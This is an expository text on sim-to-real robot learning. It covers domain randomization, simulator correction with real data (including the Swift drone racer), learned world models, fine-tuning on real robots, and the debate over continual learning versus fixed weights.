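The assumption that mistakes are never permanent also excludes many practical problems. For example, a robot that has to step on ice to find out whether it will hold may fall through and be unable to try again. Chen and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, the loss can grow in proportion to H even if their other assumptions hold.

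*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists two main theoretical advances since then: the work on linear systems by Fujinami and colleagues, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), which covers ranges fitted to recorded real data.

### Recent results on real robots

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes robot-arm policies trained entirely in simulation, using homes from the MolmoSpaces collection. The researchers varied the lighting, surface textures, camera positions, friction, masses and joint damping, and added noise to the actions. The policies learned by imitating 1.7 million demonstrations from scripted planners, not by reinforcement learning. Some demonstrations included failures followed by new attempts.

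The main policy, MolmoBot, successfully picked up and placed real objects in 79.2 percent of 120 trials across four settings. A leading policy, π0.5, which learned from more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 percent. The difference is much too large to be due to chance.

The paper attributes this advantage to the training data, but the model clearly matters too. A second policy used the same architecture as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and learned from the simulated data. It did much better than π0, which supports the claim about data, but its success rate was 46.5 percent, 33 percentage points lower than MolmoBot's.

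The researchers varied one aspect of the training data at a time and tested each resulting policy in 30 trials on a real arm. Policies trained on more demonstrations performed better. A wider range of object types helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real arm soon levelled off. Adding more simulated homes made little difference in simulation or on the real arm.

Memory also had little effect on these tasks. In simulation, a policy that used only current images had an average success rate of 61.6 percent, and one that also used images from half a second earlier had a rate of 64.1 percent. The second policy had trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference. Adding still earlier images lowered the rate to 62.4 percent. Picking up a rigid object may require little inference about its dynamics.

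Opening doors was harder. A specialised policy succeeded in 77.7 percent of simulated trials, but on a real robot it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults contributed to the failures, and nine trials are too few to estimate the real-world success rate reliably.

Training walking robots across many simulated variants has become fast. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained two humanoids, the G1 and the T1, to follow speed commands while the simulator varied friction, masses, motor control and delays. The hardest setting also pushed the robots every one to three seconds. Two recent algorithms produced walking policies within 15 minutes, whereas proximal policy optimization struggled with the frequent pushes. The researchers report that training on rough terrain made the real robots walk more steadily.

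### Why randomization fails

The ranges may be too narrow to include the real conditions. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained humanoids to imitate recorded human movements. They walked well in simulation, but the real robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle, because their ankles did not give way enough. The researchers then added random bumps to the simulated ground, but still began training on a flat surface so that the policy could learn a humanlike style before training on rough terrain.

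The real system may also change and fall outside a simulated range that once included it. OpenAI's earlier policy for turning a block averaged 18.8 consecutive successes on the real hand. When Akkaya and colleagues reran the same policy after changing the hardware, it averaged 4.0. They think the hardware changes caused the drop.

Overly wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. Suppose an engineer who is unsure about the floor raises the share of icy episodes from 10 to 60 percent. Running then has an average return of 58, while slow walking still has 60, so a policy without memory learns to walk slowly everywhere. If the real floor is dry, the robot's return is 40 points lower than it would be if it ran. *FADA* (2026) reports that broad randomization often makes humanoid policies overly conservative. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, the policy without inference covered an average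 of 1.13 metres, compared with 1.34 metres for Rapid Motor Adaptation.

Memory reduces this problem, because the policy that tests the floor first would still average 74 with the icier mix. Automatically widening the ranges also helps, because the widening stops when the policy can no longer handle them, but it can't show whether the ranges include the real system. A policy with a good average can still be dangerous in some variants, and *SPiDR* (2025) notes that even limiting average harm across the variants doesn't guarantee safety on the real system.

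Some real effects, such as the softness of the gym mat on which TOCABI fell, don't correspond to any parameter in the simulator. The A1 had also trained on rigid ground, but it crossed its mattress. It is much lighter and has four legs, and training on uneven ground with varied motor strength may have produced movements similar enough to those on foam.

Akkaya and colleagues tried to cover effects missing from the simulator by letting randomly generated neural networks disturb the simulated hand. The real hand could still turn the cube when it wore a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together, although neither had been part of training. The researchers did not measure how often the hand succeeded in these tests.

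## Correcting the simulator with real data

Engineers can use recordings of the real system to correct the simulator, then train the policy in the corrected version. Unlike random disturbances, which may prepare a policy for effects that its simulator leaves out, these recordings contain information about how the real system behaves. The corrections range from changing a single number to replacing all of the simulator's equations with a neural network.

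### A block that slides too far

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* writes a simulator's next state as f_sim(x, u, e), where x is the current state, u is the action and e stands for parameters such as mass. System identification looks for the parameters whose predictions best match a recording:

minimise over e: Σ ‖ x_real,t+1 − f_sim(x_real,t, u_t, e) ‖²

Suppose a simulator assumes friction slows a sliding block by 2 metres per second every second. If the block starts at 3 metres per second, it slides 2.25 metres in the simulator, but the real block stops after 1.5 metres. In a recording, the real block loses 0.06 metres per second every fiftieth of a second, while the simulator predicts 0.04. Raising the simulated deceleration from 2 to 3 removes the error at every starting speed. One slide provides about fifty measurements of a single unknown number, so some noise has little effect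 on the estimate.

On a film of oil, the block meets more resistance the faster it moves. If its deceleration is 1 + v, where v is its speed, a block that starts at 3 metres per second stops after 1.61 metres. A constant deceleration of 2.79 gives the same stopping distance, so an engineer who checked only that distance would miss the error. But the identified simulator is wrong for blocks that start faster or slower, and more recordings won't help, because no constant is right at every speed.

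The engineer could add a term for speed to the equation and fit two numbers, but only after realising that speed matters. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Learning on the Fly* that identification can represent only what the equations already include.

A residual model learns the difference between the real next state and the one the simulator predicts, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the missing term. The original simulator subtracts 0.04 from the speed at every step. On oil, the real block loses 0.08 at a speed of 3, 0.04 at a speed of 1 and 0.03 at a speed of 0.5. The residuals are therefore −0.04, 0 and +0.01, which lie on the line 0.02 − 0.02v. Adding this line to the simulator's prediction reproduces the real block's motion.

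The table gives stopping distances in metres. Both residual models learned from a single slide that started at 3 metres per second.

| Starting speed | Real block | Best constant friction | Residual from fitted line | Residual from nearest recorded speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 6 | 4.05 | 6.46 | 4.05 | 4.99 |

The model in the last column looks up the closest speed in the recording. Above 3 metres per second, it keeps applying the correction for that speed, which is too weak. The fitted line works at 6 metres per second only because the real friction also follows a line. A neural network trained on the same slide could predict almost anything at 6 metres per second.

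### Correcting the command

Engineers can also keep the simulator unchanged and adjust the commands sent to the real system so that it behaves as the simulator predicts. Suppose the block has a motor that adds u to its acceleration. The simulator predicts an acceleration of u − 2, but the real block on oil accelerates at u − 1 − v. If a program adds v − 1 to every command, the real block also accelerates at u − 2, and the policy needs no retraining.

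This works only while the motor has unused power. At 3 metres per second, the correction requires 2 more units of acceleration, which the motor can't supply if the policy is already using its full power. The command must also be able to affect the part of the motion that is wrong. The propellers of an ordinary drone all push in the same direction relative to its body, so the drone has to tilt before it can use their thrust to cancel a gust from the side.

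The same idea works in reverse inside the simulator. The program replaces each command with one that has the same effect in simulation as the original would have in reality. The policy then trains with the real system's weaknesses and can learn to plan around them.

### Swift

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone racing system that relied on residual models and beat human champions. During races, Swift used only its own sensors and onboard computer.

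The initial simulator was unusually detailed. It modeled the battery and the drone's flight controller, and it predicted the commands to individual motors to within 1 percent. The coefficients in its formulas for drag and other aerodynamic forces were fitted to real flights, a form of system identification. The first policy trained for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation, without randomizing the dynamics.

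That policy then flew the real track for about 50 seconds in total while motion-capture cameras measured the drone's true position. The team compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions to calculate the dynamics residual, an extra acceleration that depended on the drone's state and thrust. They had only 800 to 1,000 samples, so they used a simple model that averages the five most similar samples.

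The researchers also learned a residual for perception. The drone estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and at high speed the images blurred and the estimate drifted. Because the drift varied from flight to flight, they fitted Gaussian processes, statistical models that can generate many plausible patterns of drift, rather than a single correction. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps with both residuals in the simulator.

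Swift then raced three champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Four of its ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Its fastest race time was half a second ahead of the best human time.

Swift and the human pilots each had advantages in the contest. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and had motion sensors, while the pilots couldn't feel the drone accelerate. The pilots' cameras sent four times as many images per second. The pilots could also carry on after a crash and cope with changes in lighting, neither of which Swift had learned to do.

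Simulated tests suggest that the residuals mattered. Once the tests included realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, neither a policy trained without real data nor one trained with domain randomization could complete a lap. Swift completed the track in every setting. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the simulated noise came from the same model that Swift had trained on. When they gave the competing methods the noise model too, the methods improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

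### Correcting the simulator in flight

Swift's engineers collected the data, corrected the simulator, and then retrained the policy. In later work from the same Zurich laboratory, Pan and colleagues repeat this cycle while the drone is flying. They start with a crude model of the drone and continually update a neural network that predicts the acceleration this model misses. A copy of the policy trains in the corrected simulator, and the drone receives the new weights as they become available.

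Training takes only seconds because the simulator is differentiable. The program works backward through a simulated flight to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the return, so it doesn't need trial and error. According to *Reticulating Splines*, Arthur Bryson devised this way of computing gradients for control problems in 1962.

In hovering tests with a large disturbance, this method kept the drone an average of 0.105 metres from its target. The average error was 0.231 metres for DATT, a learned policy that adapts without changing its weights, and 0.552 metres for a conventional adaptive controller. With no disturbance, DATT did about as well as the new method, so the benefit came from conditions that DATT's training had not prepared it for.

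*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle to make a drone fly faster. Its residual network corrects the acceleration and adjusts the simulated turning commands, which is the reverse form of the command correction described above. Simulated flights are short and start from states the real drone has just visited. A separate procedure speeds up the planned route as long as the drone's predicted distance from the route stays below a limit.

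The drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. Each update took about nine seconds of computing. The team also clipped the propellers and attached a 60-gram weight to the 192-gram drone, and in each case one update of the residual model removed most of the extra tracking error. In a simulated wind, the drone reached 6.8 metres per second, while a version without the residual model and the restarts from real states stayed at 4.7.

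These flights took place under motion-capture cameras, with the learning done on a workstation beside the track, so they don't show that the method would work outdoors or in a race like Swift's. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the weights fixed in flight. It used a world model trained to estimate quantities that only the simulator could provide, such as the maximum motor speed. As the real drone's battery ran down, the model estimated the drop in maximum motor speed and the drone changed its flight path. The drone reached 21 metres per second.

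### Rebuilding a scene from images

Simulating a drone racing through an empty hall requires a good model of the drone, but simulating a robot arm that packs boxes also requires models of the boxes, the table and everything else the arm might touch. Real-to-sim reconstruction builds these models from images. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the photographs. The result can look very realistic, but NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* reports that each scene can take more than an hour to set up.

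Photographs also reveal little about dynamics. A full box and an empty one can look identical, and a robot that uses only enough force for the empty one may fail to lift the full one. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that records the scene, the robot and the robot's interactions with the objects. The system then varies the objects, clutter, lighting and physics to turn one real task into thousands of simulated ones. In one demonstration, a simulated and a real two-armed robot carried out the same fixed commands to pack a box, and the objects' movements closely matched.

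World Labs, which had just acquired the startup behind the system, says this is the first time that policies trained entirely in simulation have transferred directly across diverse robots and tasks. This claim is hard to reconcile with *MolmoB0T*, which had reported four months earlier that policies trained only in simulation transferred to real arms and mobile robots. World Labs acknowledges that cables, packaging and tools deform in ways that simple models can't fully capture.

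### Learning the whole simulator

A world model can be learned without equations for contact or deformation, but this takes enough data to cover mistakes as well as successes. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gets most of these data from an ordinary simulator and uses real data only for the part most likely to be wrong.

They use reinforcement learning to train an expert policy in the simulator. They then generate simulated runs that mix the expert's actions with those of half-trained policies and with random disturbances, so the data include mistakes and recoveries. They train the robot arm's model on 100,000 such runs and the Go2's on 100 million.

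The world model's encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short list of numbers, 64 for the arm. A dynamics network predicts how these numbers will change if the robot takes a given sequence of actions, and other networks estimate the reward and value of the predicted states. To act, the robot compares many possible action sequences, forms a plan based on the best ones, carries out the start of it, and then plans again.

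On the real robot, Levy and colleagues update only the dynamics network. They compare its predictions with the encoder's output for later observations, so they don't need to measure rewards. Keeping the other networks fixed assumes that the robot's progress looks much the same in simulation and in reality. A peg close to its hole is better placed than one far away, whatever the friction, and the planner only needs the values to rank states correctly.

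They tested the method on four tasks. The arm had to insert a peg into a hole and screw a leg into a table. The Go2 had to cross two slippery sloping panels with plastic on its feet and walk over two overlapping memory-foam pads, each five centimetres thick. The simulator did not model soft ground like this.

After 15 to 30 minutes of real data, the method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative. Some alternatives used reinforcement learning to update the policy itself on real trials, which often made the policy worse. On the arm, the alternatives also included two policies trained to imitate 100 human demonstrations. The method's advantage grew when the objects started anywhere in a 35-centimetre square instead of a 2-centimetre one.

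Each arm result comes from 20 trials and each Go2 result from 15, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The arm comparison also gave the new method an advantage, because it could use detailed rewards learned in simulation, whereas two of the competing reinforcement learning methods learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. On the Go2, all the methods used the same learned reward, and the new method still did best.

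After the update, the model's average prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019 on a slope recording it had not trained on. The model had previously predicted that a foot would stay planted, but it now correctly predicted that the foot would slip.

Changing the encoder during the update ruined performance, because the fixed reward and value networks then received inputs unlike those they had learned from. The variety of the simulated data mattered as much. In simulation, training only on expert runs reduced the success rate from 90 to 10 percent for the peg and from 85 to 5 percent for the table leg. Singh's learned simulators had a similar weakness, because the recordings they were trained on contained no falls. Keeping the value network fixed also has a drawback, because the robot stops improving once the network no longer distinguishes a good outcome from a better one.

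### Accuracy where the policy goes

All of these corrections depend on which situations the recordings contain. In the block example, the recording stopped at 3 metres per second. If a policy trained in the corrected simulator earns more reward at 6 metres per second, it will use that speed, where the correction is untested. The engineer can record some faster slides and correct the simulator again, but the simulator has to be accurate in the situations the policy reaches, and a policy trained in the new simulator may use yet another speed.

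Dann and colleagues measure the mismatch with a coverage constant, κ, which is the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the recordings. If high speeds make up 1 percent of the recorded steps but half of the new policy's steps, κ is at least 50. When κ is exactly 50, an average error of 0.001 on the recorded steps could become an average of 0.05 on the policy's steps. If the recordings contain no high speeds, the policy's error could be arbitrarily large.

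They propose judging a simulator by its largest performance gap over all the policies that might train in it:

minimise over simulators: max over π: | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |

This standard ignores errors that don't affect the return. Their example is a television showing static in the background. A simulator trained to predict everything may use much of its capacity on the static, although no policy would benefit. Levy and colleagues found some support for this when they also trained their world model to reproduce the raw sensor readings, and its success with the peg fell from 90 to 32 percent in simulation. However, the Go2's reward rose slightly, so predicting extra detail isn't always harmful.

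Searching every policy for the largest gap is impractical, so Dann and colleagues treat the search as another reinforcement learning problem. An agent acts in the real environment and receives a reward equal to the simulator's error at each step. It learns to seek out situations where the simulator is wrong, and the data it collects there correct the simulator. Dann and colleagues prove that this cycle converges under their assumptions. In experiments, it reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

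The experiments used a controlled two-dimensional problem, where a bad action does no damage. A real drone rewarded for finding where its simulator is wrong would probably crash often. Ren and colleagues' drone learns only from flights it would make anyway, and they note that its model remains inaccurate near the limits of what the drone can do. They suggest exploring those limits safely as future work.

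Sometimes the simpler cycle is enough. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated their cycle, measuring new residuals with the corrected policy and training again, the policy's behaviour barely changed. Swift always flew the same track, so the first 50 seconds of data probably covered most of what later policies did. Initial data from a household robot would probably cover less of what its later policies did, because it has a much wider choice of things to do.

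### Whether rebuilt simulators will be enough

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that simulators rebuilt from real scenes will supply the last missing piece of robot learning. He bases this on the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text. Imitation taught them to guess confidently when they didn't know an answer. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable by rewarding whole attempts for reaching the right result, and Vedder writes that it now uses most of the computing in training.

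He argues that robot policies are still at the imitation stage and have similar reliability problems. Having people correct a robot's mistakes on every new task would take too much work, so robots will need reinforcement learning too. He is highly confident that this training will happen in conventional physics simulators built from real scenes, and that the resulting policies will then be transferred back to real robots.

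The simulator is the weakest point in the comparison with language models. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem exactly, so a model that learns to pass this check has learned arithmetic. A simulated kitchen only approximates the real one, and a policy can earn reward by exploiting errors in the simulation.

Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hammer a nail. The hand never learned when it was rewarded only for success. With extra rewards for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly, in a way that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator handled friction imperfectly. When given 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

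Vedder's plan avoids the problem of slow learning by starting with imitation, but the friction is still a problem. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed doubted that simulation would be enough for tasks like this, although nearly every company that makes humanoids uses it to teach them to walk. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the MolmoBot project, and Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, are more optimistic. They expect that enough variety in simulation will let a policy cope with the real world, which would make exact reconstruction less important.

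So far, the strongest results involve rigid objects or objects with simple joints. *MolmoB0T* lists tasks with complicated contact and soft objects as open problems. Levy and colleagues' results with the peg and the table leg suggest that a modest amount of real data can correct errors in simulated contact, at least between rigid parts. Cloth, rope and food change shape when touched, so a scan made before the task soon goes out of date. According to *MolmoB0T*, even tasks it can simulate may require data from the place where the robot will work, including the robot's own failures there, for reliable use.

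## Learning on the real system, before and after deployment

Real trials can improve a policy directly as well as correct a simulator, but learning this way takes many trials. Jeen notes that several standard algorithms, including proximal policy optimization, need on the order of ten million samples in complex simulated environments. At 20 actions a second, one robot would take almost six days of nonstop operation to perform ten million actions, not counting resets and repairs. Zhou and colleagues' agent took 19 days to play ten million steps of Breakout on a real screen and keyboard. A heating controller that acts once every ten minutes would need about 190 years for the same number of actions.

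### Getting more from each trial

Proximal policy optimization is an on-policy method, so it learns only from actions chosen by the current policy and discards each batch after using it. An off-policy method stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly.

Many off-policy methods train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Each recorded step gives the critic a target:

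target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the recording, while a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. A clumsy attempt from last week is therefore still useful, because it shows how the robot responds to an action, and the critic estimates the value of what the current policy would do next. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly.

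Reusing data in this way often cuts the number of samples needed about tenfold, which would bring 139 hours down to 14. Training the critic several times for each real step reduces the number further, but too many updates on the same data make the critic overfit.

Demonstrations help when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot gets a reward only when it inserts a plug into a socket, and an untrained policy succeeds once in 5,000 attempts. At ten seconds an attempt, the first reward takes about 14 hours on average. Twenty demonstrations put twenty successes in the replay buffer before training starts. A person can also take over when the robot is about to fail, which adds examples of recovery from the policy's own mistakes. Demonstrations and interventions both speed up learning considerably, but they take a lot of human work.

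Learning a model of the system while controlling it can save even more trials. Jeen tested a heating and cooling controller called PEARL on detailed simulations of three buildings, which stood in for real ones. PEARL started with no data and had a three-hour trial period of 18 steps, during which it chose the actions whose results it could predict least well. It then used its learned model to plan and updated the model once a day. Jeen reports that PEARL can cut a building's annual emissions by about 30 percent compared with a conventional rule-based controller, while keeping the rooms comfortable.

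### When real training makes a policy worse

Starting from a simulator-trained policy lets a robot skip the early stage of almost random movement. But further training on the real robot can make the policy worse, as it often did in Levy and colleagues' experiments. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) investigates what prevents this, using more than 100 training runs on three robots with Soft Actor-Critic, a common off-policy algorithm.

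| Robot | Task | Before real training | After real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Find, grasp and lift a cube using a camera | Reached the cube but often failed to grasp it | Almost always succeeded after about ten minutes |
| Go1, a four-legged robot | Follow speed commands | Unstable at commands outside its simulated training | More stable at these commands |
| Remote-controlled race car | Park at a given spot as fast as possible | Often overshot | Parked faster and more precisely after 20 attempts |

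The ten minutes for the arm include resetting it between attempts. The car's 20 attempts add up to less than a minute and a half of driving. The Go1 result is less impressive than the other two because the team deliberately restricted the simulated training to slow commands. A policy trained in simulation on the usual range of commands already worked well on the real robot.

These results required several precautions, without which performance can enter what researchers call a downward spiral. The critic learned its values in the simulator, so some are wrong on the real robot. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, for example, the critic gives a high value to braking late, and the real car slides past the goal into states that were rare in training. Some of the critic's estimates in these states are much too high, so the actor shifts toward the overrated actions, which take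 the car into even less familiar states.

The team also analysed the spiral mathematically. New data leave the critic with some error e. If each critic update multiplies this error by a factor q below 1, and the actor waits for M critic updates before changing, the error distorts the actor's change by at most:

β × C × qᴹ × e

Here β is the actor's learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the actor, and C measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the actor. With q = 0.9, 90 percent of the error remains after one critic update and 12 percent after 20. The formula is an approximation that holds when the critic is close to the right values, so it is more useful for understanding why the remedy works than for predicting when a robot will need it.

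On the real robots, the team updated the actor once every 20 critic updates and gave it a low learning rate. When they updated both networks equally often and with the same learning rate, as is common, none of the three robots improved. In simulated tests where the dynamics changed after training, waiting longer between actor updates also made learning more stable, with both Soft Actor-Critic and another algorithm, TD3.

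The other main precaution is to start training with data already in the replay buffer. Engineers can keep the simulator's data and gradually replace it with real data, or let the robot collect real data with the original policy before training starts. Without this preparation, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, though the arm learned well either way. Data from earlier real experiments also sped up learning on all three robots.

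The scale of the original simulation mattered too. A Go1 policy trained in 128 simulated variants scored about as well in simulation as one trained in 8,192, but was much less stable on the real robot. Every experiment used three random seeds, and a person still had to reset and supervise the robots.

### Results from short periods of practice

A simulator can remain useful after real training starts. In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of three robot tasks and trained a camera-based policy in each one. During real training, half of each batch came from that policy's earlier successes, split equally between simulated and real ones. At every step, the simulation-trained policy and the new policy each proposed an action, and the robot usually took the one that the critic rated higher.

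The paper compares SimLauncher with RLPD and IBRL, which learn from human demonstrations. RLPD and IBRL each received 20 demonstrations, and SimLauncher received 20 successful runs of its own starting policy on the real system. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Real training time | SimLauncher | IBRL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a scale | 38 minutes | 100% | 58% | 20% |
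| Put toast into a toaster | 42 minutes | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Lift a can with a multi-fingered hand | 20 minutes | 100% | 82% | 65% |

At ten actions a second, 42 minutes allows about 25,000 actions, one four-hundredth of ten million. But the times don't include building the simulated copies, and the objects and backgrounds were fixed. The perfect scores may also somewhat overstate SimLauncher's reliability, because Wu and colleagues tested all the methods at the earliest point where it reached 100 percent. A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent has a 12 percent chance of 20 successes in a row. The other methods might also have caught up with more training.

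Some robots can learn without a simulator. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, trained a small race car entirely on real tracks. They had fitted a simulator closely to real data, but none of the policies trained in it worked on the car. On the real car, they trained a policy on four tracks in turn, then gave it 15 minutes on a fifth, where the floor had 30 to 39 percent less friction.

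| Controller | Practice on the fifth track | Average lap | Fastest lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | None | 11.50 s | 11.29 s |
| MAP, a leading conventional controller | None | 10.97 s | 10.75 s |
| Learned from scratch | About 50 minutes | 10.62 s | 9.94 s |
| Learned on four other tracks first | 15 minutes | 10.44 s | 9.96 s |

All three policies trained this way beat MAP after 15 minutes. The conventional controllers had only basic tuning, so an expert might have made them faster. A person also had to hold down a button whenever the car drove itself and release it before a crash, though they rarely had to release it after the first few minutes.

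Large robot models can also improve from their own trials. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) describes Physical Intelligence's successor to its π0 and π0.5 models, which learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A second network estimates whether each action did better or worse than expected. The model is trained on actions labelled with these ratings, so engineers can then prompt it for the better ones. The company reports that on some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. If the failure rate had been 20 percent, halving it would still leave one failure in ten attempts, which may be too many for a robot that works alone.

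### Whether a policy should ever stop learning

In most of these experiments, the robot practises for a while and then stops updating its policy. Supporters of continual learning think the policy's weights should keep changing for as long as the robot is in use. One of their main arguments is Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis. If the world is too complex for an agent to store the best response to every situation, the agent should use its limited capacity for its current situation and keep revising what it has learned, which researchers call tracking.

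Tracking can beat the best fixed policy even if the world never changes. Suppose a delivery robot crosses equal stretches of tile and carpet, and its policy is one number, the push it gives its wheels. The right push is 1 on tile and 3 on carpet, but the robot has no sensor that can distinguish them. The loss at each step is the squared error in the push. The best fixed push is 2, which gives a loss of 1 at every step.

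Suppose that after each step the robot can work out the right push from how far it moved, and then adjusts its push halfway toward that value. When it passes from tile to carpet, its errors are 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The losses are 4, 1, ¼ and so on, which add up to about 5.3, or an average of about 0.05 per step over 100 steps of carpet.

| Steps before the floor changes | Average loss, best fixed push | Average loss, push that keeps updating |
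|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Updating helps here because the next step is usually on the same floor as the last one. When the floor changes every two steps, the robot is always adjusting to a floor it is about to leave, so it would do better to stop learning.

A less limited robot wouldn't need to update its weights. With a floor sensor and room to store two numbers, it would have no loss. Even without the sensor, a policy with fixed weights could keep the current push in memory and adjust it in the same way. The example therefore shows only that the robot has to adapt, which it could do without changing its weights. The weights would have to change only if the robot met something they couldn't handle, whatever its memory contained.

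### Formal versions of the hypothesis

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment with simple, fixed rules that still looks changeable to a small agent. The environment is a row of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, under a rule called Rule 110. The agent sees part of the row and must predict what comes next, but the hidden cells keep influencing the ones it sees. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so no finite agent can learn everything about what the row might do.

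They propose that in a suitably big world, increasing an agent's capacity should always reduce its prediction error by a similar factor. For example, an agent with ten times the capacity might have a tenth of the error, and another tenfold increase might cut the error to a tenth again. The error never reaches zero, so there is always something left to learn.

But a limited agent doesn't always benefit from continuing to learn. Suppose a robot can remember only 100 steps on a wet tile, and the chance of slipping never changes. The latest 100 steps are then no more informative than the first 100, so the robot gains nothing by replacing the old steps with new ones. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider such environments unrealistic.

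*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, like a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, whose grid can carry out any computation. An agent that occupies a finite part of an unlimited grid is always smaller than its world, however large the agent becomes, so the paper doesn't have to impose a limit on the agent's capacity.

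They then define a goal called interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. In the practical version, the agent predicts its own future observations and actions. Its score is the prediction error it would have if it stopped learning now, minus the error it has if it continues. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning.

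The proof depends heavily on the choice of goal. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, because the two errors are then the same. A robot whose goal is to walk or sort parcels may have no such reason to keep learning. The result shows that in some problems an agent of any size should keep learning, but not how many practical tasks are like this.

### Evidence from systems in use

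Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make a more practical case, in a position paper, that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual. Their claim covers only systems that can't reach an optimal policy but still receive a reward signal after deployment. This excludes, for example, a program that has solved draughts, because it has nothing left to learn.

They give four reasons why such systems face change. An agent's own actions can alter its environment, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The environment can change by itself, for example when a machine wears out. The owners may later want something different from the system. And some situations will be new because training was finite.

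One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' responses and release new versions every 1.5 to 2 hours. The system came to show 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Another example is an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft began using in 2021. It learns from each match between a driver and a passenger, and Lyft credits it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

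Both examples show that continual learning can work commercially, but they don't isolate its benefit. Cursor might have made the same gains by training on user feedback less often than every two hours. Both companies also receive huge amounts of feedback, and one bad suggestion does little harm. Robots often lack such feedback. Dao and Fern's Go2, for example, would need extra sensors to calculate its reward before Behdin and colleagues' claim could apply to it.

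They also ran a controlled experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The agent has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction grows over 250,000 steps. They compared an agent that kept learning with copies of it whose weights were frozen at various points. The later frozen copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one they got worse as the friction rose, while the learner continued to do well. The pattern held across 30 runs.

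The experiment shows what happens when the dynamics leave the range that training covered. It doesn't show whether a learner would beat a fixed policy that engineers had prepared for rust, because the frozen policies had never practised with the higher friction and had no memory from which to infer it. Methods such as Rapid Motor Adaptation provide both the practice and the memory.

Behdin and colleagues also cite a 2007 result by Sutton, Koop and Silver that isn't limited to wear. It showed that tracking can beat settling on a fixed solution even in an unchanging environment, provided that the agent's observations don't reveal the full state, as is the case for the delivery robot.

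### The case for fixed weights

If deep networks converge on a shared model of reality, as the platonic representation hypothesis predicts, a large model trained on broad enough data might already encode how worn motors, wet floors and soft mattresses behave. It would then only have to identify them from its recent observations, without further weight updates.

The evidence for this view comes mainly from policies that already work in unfamiliar conditions. MolmoBot picked up real objects after training only in simulation, and Kumar, Fu and colleagues' A1 robot crossed a mattress with its network weights fixed. But these tests were short, so they provide little evidence about how a robot would perform over years of work. Convergence between networks wouldn't be conclusive either, because networks trained on similar data could all lack the same information.

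Both hypotheses predict better results from larger models, so such results don't show which one is right. They differ on whether the remaining errors eventually become too small to matter. On a robot, that also depends on how large a model its computer can run quickly enough.

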